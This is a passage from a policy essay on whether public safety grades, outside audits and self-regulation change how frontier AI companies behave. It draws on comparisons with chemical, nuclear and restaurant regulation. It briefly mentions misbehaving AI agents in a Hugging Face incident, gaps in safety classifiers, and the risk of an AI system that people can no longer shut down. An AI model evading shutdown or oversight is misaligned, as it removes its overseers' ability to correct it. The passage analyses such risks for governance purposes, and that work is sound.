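A second public comparison followed in December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything. The firm tests companies' closed models through the same services that customers use. It launched the index alongside a list of risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both have their own safety frameworks. Industry partners helped identify the harms of most concern.

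Neither comparison can show whether a company follows its whole framework. Testers of public products can't examine unreleased models, protection against theft or the reasons for a release. They would also have missed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, because it affected contractors, not the public. A weak safeguard breaks a promise only if the framework required a stronger one for that model, and that requirement may depend on confidential tests of what the model can do.

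### Employees who speak out

Employees can see much of what outside testers can't. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives the board quarterly updates on the reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the public learns of an internal report only if the company or the employee publishes it. Even when Anthropic confirms a breach that matters for safety, its policy says only that it "may" give public notice.

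In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the group of employees guaranteed to see the complete risk report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. As a result, fewer people can notice if the full version contradicts the public one.

California's law offers whistleblowers some protection, but Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for it. Even with strong protection, whistleblowing would be an unreliable form of inspection because it depends on the right person noticing a problem, understanding it and being willing to risk their career to report it.

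### Proposals for better audits

Most current proposals would make outside access more regular. METR (2025) plans to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. In July 2026 it outlined what access outside investigators would need after an AI agent misbehaves, and it has since published a brief investigation of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that besides access, evaluators need the right expertise and consistent methods, and that they may need a model's weights to reproduce a test.

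Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, and aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support the evaluators. The comparison is generous for now, because bank examiners work for public authorities that have a legal right to inspect, while METR's staff are at Anthropic at the company's invitation. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. Some legislators want to make auditors compulsory, which would at least remove the company's power to refuse them.

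Companies reply that they have to keep some information secret for safety, such as details of their security and the results of biological tests, which could help a terrorist. FAR.AI withheld some of its own attacks. Every outside organisation that holds a company's secrets also becomes a target. In two incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

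These are good reasons to show some evidence only to trusted evaluators, but they don't justify every redaction. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it might make the world safer by slowing a race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by asking external reviewers to say whether its redactions are justified and whether they affect any disagreement. Companies could also disclose many facts that wouldn't help thieves or rivals, such as when they finished their tests, who approved a release, and whether the safeguards they had announced were running.

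## Does public grading change what companies do?

Public grading has persuaded several companies to tell graders more about themselves, and it may have helped get one whistleblowing policy published. No bad grade in the cases below clearly changed how a company tests, secures or releases its models. Some safety frameworks became more complete while the grades were coming out, but laws requiring frameworks were also on their way, and those laws explain the improvement at least as well.

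### Who would have to act

A grade can change what a company does if someone the company depends on, such as a recruit, customer, investor, insurer or legislator, notices it, cares about it, and responds in a way the company wants to avoid. Executives may also act before anyone responds, because they expect such a response or dislike getting a low grade.

Public grades attract press coverage. TIME, CNBC and the Chinese outlet Sina covered the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index in December 2024. A year later, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) described the third edition as a report card that no tech company would want to display. Such coverage makes staff, customers and officials more likely to hear about a grade, but it doesn't show whether they acted on it.

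Executives seem to notice too. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and took the number of companies answering it as a sign that they care. Three of seven companies answered in July 2025, and five of eight did that December, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined. In 2026 the number stayed at five, out of nine, because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. No law obliges a company to answer a campaign group's survey, so the companies that joined are the best evidence that the index itself has changed what companies do. But answering takes little effort, and it counts towards the grade.

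Investors and legislators have pressed companies for reasons other than grades. According to the campaign post *Call on AI Companies*, shareholder representatives called on Google to improve its whistleblowing systems, but Google had still not published its policy by mid-2026. The British parliamentarians who wrote to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro did get some information, but their complaint was about a broken promise rather than a low score.

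Business customers may be harder to mobilise. Mistral, which received an F, told Axios that publishing its models' weights lets customers decide how to deploy them and build in the safety controls they need. A customer who chose Mistral for this freedom may not worry much about the company's grade.

### What the grades did over four editions

The first edition gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F, according to United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*. By July 2025 all five grades had risen, but the institute had meanwhile cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and changed some of the panel. The deadline for the Seoul commitments had also passed in February, which gave companies a separate reason to publish frameworks.

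The Future of Life Institute published numerical scores for the later editions, which make smaller movements visible.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
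| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means nothing, because its score dropped by only 0.03, just enough to cross a grade boundary. Meta improved most in Information Sharing, where it rose from D- to D+ after answering the survey for the first time since at least 2024. Judging by the letter grades, that domain accounts for nearly half of Meta's improvement. Meta also published a more detailed framework, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. The new leaders might have made these changes even if Meta had not been graded.

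xAI's fall is too large to blame on the index's new indicators. The institute added two in 2026, on safety incidents and military use, and both belong to the Current Harms domain. xAI had scored only 0.57 there in December, so even a zero would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.1. Some of the rest came from Information Sharing, where xAI dropped from C to D in the edition whose survey it ignored.

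DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to interpret as a record of its conduct. They nearly tripled between July and December 2025, although the company still had no published framework. The Future of Life Institute credited DeepSeek's employees with speaking more openly about frontier risks and the company with contributing to standards. But the institute had also begun giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, founding dean of a Beijing safety institute, had joined the panel. The summary and Zeng both remained in 2026, when DeepSeek lost most of its gain, so they can't explain the fall.

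Other changes to the panel might explain Z.ai's lower score. Two reviewers left after December and one joined. Because not every reviewer grades every domain, replacing one can change a score considerably. If three people grade a domain and one is replaced by someone who grades a full letter lower, the domain score falls by 0.33. If this happened in all six domains, the overall score would also fall by 0.33, which is more than Z.ai lost. Companies that publish little are probably the most affected by such changes, because reviewers have to decide how to grade missing information.

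Returning reviewers may have become stricter as well. Anthropic and OpenAI each fell from B to C+ in Risk Assessment between December and July. Reviewers' main criticisms in July included the lack of trials measuring how much models help people cause harm and the lack of truly independent reviews, but both failings already existed in December. Perhaps reviewers expected more because the models had become more dangerous. That would be reasonable, but it would mean a company's grade can fall without any change in its conduct.

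### Advice that companies took, and advice they didn't

Companies' responses to the institute's recommendations are a more direct test of its influence than their grades. In July 2025 it listed improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort". It recommended that four companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) publish a full whistleblowing policy, as OpenAI had done. A year later only Anthropic had published a policy, and it covered only part of the subject.

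OpenAI published its own whistleblowing policy before the index existed, so the index could not have prompted it. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity. That July, insiders complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require permission before they could raise concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never barred such disclosures, and published the policy in October, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. Damaging disclosures by insiders, reported in the press, had an effect within months.

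Anthropic's case is closer to what advocates of grading hope for. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI, 2025), a Berlin non-profit, began a campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. That autumn Anthropic said in its response to the index's survey that it planned to share more soon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). In December it published its rules for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not its policies for reporting other misconduct. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company as the first to take this step without pressure from a regulator or a scandal.

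The praise may be too generous, because California had enacted SB 53 less than three months earlier. The law requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations. Anthropic therefore had a legal reason to improve its reporting procedures, although having a channel is different from publishing the rules for using it. Even without the law, it would be hard to tell whether the campaign or the index deserved the credit, because AIWI also supported the institute's research on whistleblowing.

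OpenAI then updated its own policy in January 2026. The Information reported in its headline that OpenAI had one-upped Anthropic, and suggested that other companies might now feel pressure to follow. This is the closest the whistleblowing case comes to a visible race to the top. But the same article noted that European and Californian law now mandated such protections, and that both companies had lobbied against laws containing them.

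Publication doesn't guarantee a good policy. When the Future of Life Institute scored the policies out of ten in 2026, Anthropic got 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4, while Google got 5.6 for an unpublished policy it had described in the survey. No company earned any points for monitoring for retaliation after an investigation ends. Reviewers thought Meta's written policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent.

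Other companies resisted. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies. AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter from one company, which it declined to name.

The remaining recommendations had mixed results. xAI replaced its draft framework with a finished one in August 2025, within weeks of the institute's advice to strengthen it, but xAI had already promised governments a framework at the Seoul summit. Its grade for the framework didn't improve, and reviewers in 2026 still considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute had also asked Z.ai and DeepSeek for frameworks, but neither had published one.

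Praise hasn't reliably kept companies from dropping the practices they were praised for, either. In July 2025 reviewers commended Anthropic for not training its models on users' data and for being the only company to test, with human participants, whether its model could help people with bioterrorism. The following month Anthropic began training on users' conversations by default. By December its latest risk assessments no longer included a human trial. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but ranking first in the index didn't prevent them, and it ranked first again despite them.

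### Grades or legal deadlines?

Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated safety frameworks. The institute itself links this to approaching compliance deadlines in the United States and Europe. That is consistent with statements by OpenAI and Anthropic, which both say they keep a separate framework to address the new laws.

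Whoever drafted Meta's survey answer probably had California's statute in mind. Meta said it was developing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the statute's wording. Meta's protocol will also cover breaches of its own framework, so it isn't just a copy of the law.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by May 2024, before the first edition of the index and before California passed SB 53, so neither can have prompted those first frameworks. Both could have influenced later revisions, but the law's deadlines and the index's editions came too close together to separate their effects by timing.

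The index's content has also become harder to separate from the law's. In December 2025 the institute began showing reviewers which parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI corresponded to each domain, and in 2026 it added the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers didn't have to grade companies against the code or these laws, but a company that prepares carefully for the law will tend to have more of what reviewers look for. Its grade may then rise because of the law, while outsiders credit the index for the improvement.

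The updates didn't always earn better grades. Between December and July, Anthropic's and Meta's grades for their frameworks rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's fell.

The contrast is clearer in China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud ignored the survey in both of the last two editions and published no framework. Reviewers did commend Chinese companies for watermarking AI-generated content, which binding national standards require. The comparison is limited because labelling content is much easier than controlling a dangerous model. Still, a legal duty produced a safety practice in companies whose behaviour the index had apparently not changed.

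### Did Anthropic start a race to the top?

Anthropic claims to have influenced other companies in a different way, by example. In February 2026 it wrote that its 2023 policy had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

The claim is plausible because the frameworks resemble each other, and once one company has published a framework, it is awkward for rivals to say that it can't be done. Anthropic is also fairly candid about failure in its account. It admits that its thresholds did not create the agreement about risks that it had hoped for, because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed them.

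But the companies had other reasons to adopt similar frameworks. METR had already proposed the idea, and by the autumn of 2023 the American and British governments had both asked leading developers for safety commitments or policies. Google DeepMind published its framework in the same month as the Seoul summit, where companies promised to produce one. Anthropic may have influenced the form of its rivals' frameworks, while governments may have prompted those rivals to write them. To know how much each mattered, we would need to hear from the people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who made the decision.

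Anthropic also says that some companies have adopted biological weapons classifiers similar to its own. If they copied Anthropic, that would be more impressive than copying a document, because classifiers cost money to run and can annoy customers. But it would be evidence that companies watch their competitors, which they would do even without public grading.

### Companies that don't respond

The three companies with failing grades in 2026 come from the United States, China and Europe, and they have reacted differently. xAI answered the survey in both 2025 editions and then stopped. Cooperation had not earned it a respectable grade, and a company that expects to fail anyway may see no point in helping the grader.

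DeepSeek did not answer in any of the last three editions. The institute acknowledges that its method is rather Western-centric, and that Chinese companies have less reason to publish voluntary commitments because they already work under binding rules. An American campaign group may also have little influence over the people whose opinions matter to DeepSeek, such as Chinese officials and customers.

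Mistral rejects the graders' assumptions. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, and that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" is itself a risk. Mistral has received only one grade from the institute, so it is too early to say that grading can't change its behaviour. But a company has less reason to be embarrassed by a low grade if it believes the grade results from sticking to its principles, or can present it that way to customers.

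However, answering the survey does not reliably show that a company is willing to change. Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering. Z.ai has answered every survey since then, and by December 2025 it had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. Seven months later it still had not published a framework, and reviewers described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

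### What would settle the question

The institute could ask its current panel to regrade the evidence from an earlier edition, to see how much of a change in grades comes from the graders. If the panel gave DeepSeek's December 2025 evidence an F, the company's later drop in grade would be weak evidence that its conduct had changed. Reviewers might remember the old grades, so it would help to include some people who had never seen them.

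Graders could run an experiment to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of law. There are too few frontier companies to compare graded ones with ungraded ones, but each receives several recommendations. The institute could send a company all of its recommendations privately, publish a random half, and compare how many of each half the company had adopted by the next edition. The same laws would apply to both halves, so a consistent difference across companies would be good evidence that publicity matters. The institute would have to keep some criticism private for about six months, which a campaigning organisation might find hard to justify.

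Researchers could also look for the intermediate steps by asking engineers who turned down job offers whether the company's grade influenced their decision, or by checking whether buyers and insurers mention grades in their contracts. Tegmark's claim about internal discussions would be much stronger if a company released minutes showing that executives delayed a release or paid for a test because of a grade.

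## What happened in other industries that relied on ratings and self-regulation?

In other industries, ratings and self-regulation have improved conduct mostly where a regulator backed them. The American chemical industry's voluntary safety code had no penalties, and signatories did not clean up faster than companies that stayed out. Nuclear plant operators policed one another with more success, but their regulator could shut a plant down, and one operator's accident could hurt them all. In these and similar cases, scrutiny worked better when outsiders had comparable, verified data, when those who saw it could act on it, when the law was a credible threat, and when harm showed up soon enough to correct. Frontier AI meets the first three conditions only in part, and it may not meet the last for the worst harms.

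### A code that nobody checked

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies also damaged the reputations of careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

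The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes didn't specify what results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but after about a decade it had never done so.

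The best-known test of the programme is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law already required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

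The firms that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in their sector. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they hesitate to say that the programme made its members worse, but are more confident that it did not make them better.

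The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but non-members sped up their cuts after 1990 while members continued at their old pace. Membership may have reduced the pressure on companies to improve. When every member displays the same badge, outsiders struggle to tell good members from bad ones and may turn their attention to non-members. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and distorted the later comparison.

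Safety frameworks share several of these features, since AI companies write their own, choose their own thresholds and mostly report their own progress. Public grading does address one flaw of Responsible Care, because it distinguishes between companies that would otherwise look alike. King and Lenox suggest that this kind of programme needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who could include the press and non-governmental organisations. Those outsiders need data, though, and King and Lenox note that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that the same study would have been impossible in many industries. It would be impossible for frontier AI today, because companies don't report any common yearly measure of danger comparable to pounds of a toxic chemical.

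Responsible Care had lacked scrutiny, and academic criticism helped to improve it more than a decade after the scheme began. By 2002 the industry had added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credits the research with a direct role in improving the scheme.

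### Auditors who no longer worked for the plant

Third-party audits don't guarantee accurate data. Since 1996, the most polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Auditors visit three times a year, can lose their licence for a false report, and may not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the usual price was lower than the cost of taking the required measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

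For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to randomly move about half of 473 plants in two industrial regions to a new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
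| Average fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements by a second team | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 6% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying it. So the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary), and it fell most at the dirtiest plants.

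Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. It could even order a utility to cut off a plant's electricity. The audits worked by informing a regulator that had these powers, and the experiment doesn't show that they would have reduced pollution without one. Duflo and colleagues also can't tell which of the changes mattered most, because they introduced them together. They expect that each one needed the others. For instance, without repeat measurements, auditors could have accepted the higher pay and still taken bribes.

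AI companies still choose their outside evaluators, as plants in Gujarat once chose their auditors. A central fund to pay evaluators would be fairly easy to copy. Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had dozens of qualified audit firms and very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. Repeat measurement is harder still. In Gujarat, a second team sampled the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. A large discrepancy was good evidence that the auditor had cheated. If two teams get different results from the same AI model, one may just have been better at drawing out what it can do. METR and Anthropic interpret the evidence on automated research differently without either being dishonest. Paying evaluators differently would remove a reason to please the company, but evaluators would still have to interpret ambiguous tests.

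### Who reads the grade, and what they can do about it

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of a simple public grade that works. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but the grades let customers see the results.

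*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection records with tax data for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and hospital admissions for food poisoning and similar illnesses fell by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world went on to grade restaurants, and supporters cited the fall in illness in most of the public debates about whether to do so.

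The finding that restaurant grade cards reduced illness in Los Angeles has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader had accepted it and were planning a trial of grading in Seattle when they noticed that illness data were too erratic for the trial to detect an effect of that size. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they re-examined Los Angeles using 26 years of hospital records instead of five. A huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by one contaminated egg ranch, had hit all of Southern California a few years before the cards were introduced, and illness was already falling when they arrived. Illness followed almost the same pattern in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

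| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had changed nothing, they found the same "effect" of grading there. In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the fall in illness in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that spillover from the Los Angeles cards was a possible reason. That would require grading in one county to have cut illness by about 20% across the entire region almost at once, which Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) called improbable in the title of their response.

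This also makes the rise in scores ambiguous. Jin and Leslie knew that inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could hurt a business, so they used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really were cleaner. The finding about revenue still stands, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine it. Diners apparently did read the cards and act on them, but it is much less certain that fewer of them fell ill.

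Customers have less reason to act on an AI safety grade than on a restaurant hygiene grade. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C lowers their own risk of food poisoning, but a business that drops a poorly graded AI company gives up a product it likes and gets almost no protection, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were never that company's customers. Frontier AI is more like pollution in this respect, so environmental ratings, which were written for investors, may be a more useful comparison.

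Most of the evidence comes from studies of KLD, an American agency that rated large companies on their social and environmental record. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predicted that a poor environmental rating would most affect firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain by improving. Poorly rated firms did improve more than others, mainly in heavily regulated industries and where improvement was cheap. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley later tracked toxic emissions from firms that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, these firms cut their emissions whether their rating was good or bad, and having more rated peers also affected how firms behaved. This is some of the better evidence that ratings can change what companies do, rather than just what they write, but it comes from industries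 that already had environmental regulators and measured emissions.

The ratings were only partly informative. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's list of "concerns" about a company summarised its past pollution fairly well and predicted slightly more pollution and more violations later, while its list of "strengths" predicted neither. Graders may be better at spotting a bad record than at recognising good intentions, which is a reason to be cautious about AI grades that give credit for plans.

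Praise can even backfire. In the early 1990s KLD labelled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pre-tax profits to charity, hoping that the others would catch up. In *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report that the others did not give more, and the companies labelled generous cut their giving by about a quarter, from just over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Lewis and Carlos think managers feared that shareholders would see generosity as waste. Since the companies ended up close to KLD's cut-off, some may also have realised how little they needed to give. An AI company whose investors think that safety work delays products might have either reaction. Anthropic dropped two practices in 2025 soon after reviewers had praised them, though there is no evidence that the praise was the reason.

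Silence isn't always a bad sign, though graders also tend to treat it as one. When Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants decide whether to have their grades posted online, only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues found that the best A-grade restaurants were less likely to disclose than the weaker ones, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to prove. Unless disclosure is compulsory, the public can't tell such a restaurant from one with something to hide.

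### Disclosure required by law

Since 1987, the United States has required factories above a certain size to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release, under a law passed after the Bhopal disaster. The government publishes the figures as the Toxics Release Inventory, which doesn't limit what anyone may release. The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?* explains that disclosure is meant to lead neighbours, investors and others to put pressure on polluters, at little cost to the government.

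Releases fell a long way, but the inventory may deserve less credit for this than it often gets. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concludes that the inventory's effectiveness has been overstated. If the published figures led refineries to clean up, it was probably because state and local governments used them to decide what to do. Ordinary rules on other pollutants seem to deserve more credit than they usually get. Bennear (2008) reported preliminary results with no clear sign that changes in reporting had reduced releases, but added that the first round of publicity might have had an effect that the method could not detect.

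When the government began requiring large emitters of greenhouse gases to report their emissions, power plants covered by the rule cut the carbon dioxide they emitted per unit of electricity, compared with plants that did not have to report, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. So compulsory disclosure can work by itself, at least to some extent, although carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour is an unusually clear and comparable measure.

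Publishing a crude measure of toxic releases can encourage companies to improve the number without reducing the harm much. Some states made the raw figures from the Toxics Release Inventory easier to find. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that this lowered the total weight of chemicals released but did little to reduce the risk to people's health. The total counts a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a deadly one, so a factory can cut its total a lot without becoming much safer. Companies also estimate the figures themselves, and Hamilton (2009), in *The Impact(s) of the TRI*, notes that researchers have studied why some report inaccurately or not at all.

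An AI company can likewise raise its grade by publishing the easiest missing document. The inventory still gave outsiders far more information than they have about frontier AI, because every large factory had to report the same things in the same form every year. It also made the study of Responsible Care possible. Disclosure laws for AI could be similarly useful if they required companies to report comparable facts, such as incidents, test dates and how long safeguards were out of action. They would be less useful if each company could describe its safety in its own terms.

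### Operators who shared one another's fate

Nuclear power is the best case for supporters of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential panel recommended an industry safety body, and the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, teams from INPO and other power companies inspect each reactor about every two years, and the operating company's chief executive hears their criticism in person.

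According to Wallace (2011), some members challenged the institute for its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. It now gives plants ratings that affect their insurance premiums. If a plant does not improve, the institute takes the matter to the company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of leadership or a shutdown.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, Rees considers it a surprising success, largely because each operator knew that a serious accident at any plant could finish the industry. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the official regulator, adds that operators also had a financial reason to cooperate. American law in effect made the plants insure one another against a large accident, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

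Yet the institute never had to rely on peer pressure alone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, had its own inspectors and could close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the institute had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for the oil industry after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

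Nobody can measure what INPO achieved by itself, because there is no group of American reactors without it to compare with, and the government was considering stricter rules over the same years. Some of the praise for INPO comes from people who ran it, such as its former president James Ellis. A regulator can also be tempted to do less when there is a trusted industry body. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes a commission official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

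Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that the leading companies are few, they understand the technology better than officials do, and a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on all. But the government regulated American power companies so closely that they faced little competition from one another, and an operator lost nothing by helping another plant. AI companies compete for the same customers and engineers, and if one had to withdraw a model after an accident, its rivals might gain more from the withdrawal than they lost in reputation. Some developers also publish their models' weights, which no industry body could recall.

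INPO is also weak support for *public* grading because it keeps its reports confidential. Ellis lists confidentiality among the reasons it works, along with numerical grades and insurance rates. Operators can be frank with inspectors who won't publicize their failings. The closest arrangement in AI is probably the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic, but they have no regulator to call if the company ignores them.

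AI companies face a more credible threat of legislation in some places than in others. California and the European Union have already passed laws, while the White House has ruled out a licensing regime.

### Harm that comes too late to correct

Food poisoning shows up within days and factories report their emissions every year, so if a grade or an inspection misses something, people find out and can do better next time. Some harms from AI can also be noticed and corrected this way. FAR.AI's tests exposed weak safeguards while the companies could still fix them, and the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to find similar incidents of its own.

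Safety frameworks are mainly about a different kind of harm. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that people could no longer shut down, might be impossible to reverse. Until such a disaster happened, a company with poor safeguards could have as clean a record as one with good safeguards. For example, no accident alerted outsiders to the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters.

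Meltdowns are too rare for nuclear operators to learn from one at a time, so they inspect what comes before an accident, such as how well a plant trains its staff and whether they follow procedure. AI evaluators can try the same approach, and capability thresholds are an attempt at it. But nuclear engineers had a good idea of how reactors fail and which habits prevent failure, while AI companies are still revising what their thresholds mean. A model could therefore pass every inspection because the inspectors were looking for the wrong thing.

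These programs also began only after serious accidents. Responsible Care and the Toxics Release Inventory followed Bhopal, and INPO followed Three Mile Island. Three Mile Island was a fortunate warning, since it wrecked a reactor and alarmed the country without causing a mass disaster. AI may produce similar warnings, possibly including the incidents of 2026, but nobody can count on a small accident happening before a large one. The older programs also had years to correct their mistakes, and frontier AI developers may not have that long. INPO spent its first five years establishing its authority, and Responsible Care took more than ten to accept outside verification.

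If harm can't be undone, someone needs the power to act on a warning before it happens. The nuclear regulator could close a badly run plant that had never had an accident. A grader who finds equally bad practice at an AI company can publish an F, but the company can keep operating its model.

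## What happens to a commitment when keeping it becomes costly?

Frontier AI companies' own promises to stop are the closest thing the industry has had to a regulator's shutdown order, and companies have tended to weaken these promises before they had to keep them. Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training its next model, so companies do sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but no law required the delay and Anthropic could have decided against it.

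### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, publicly committed the company not to train or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks at an acceptable level.

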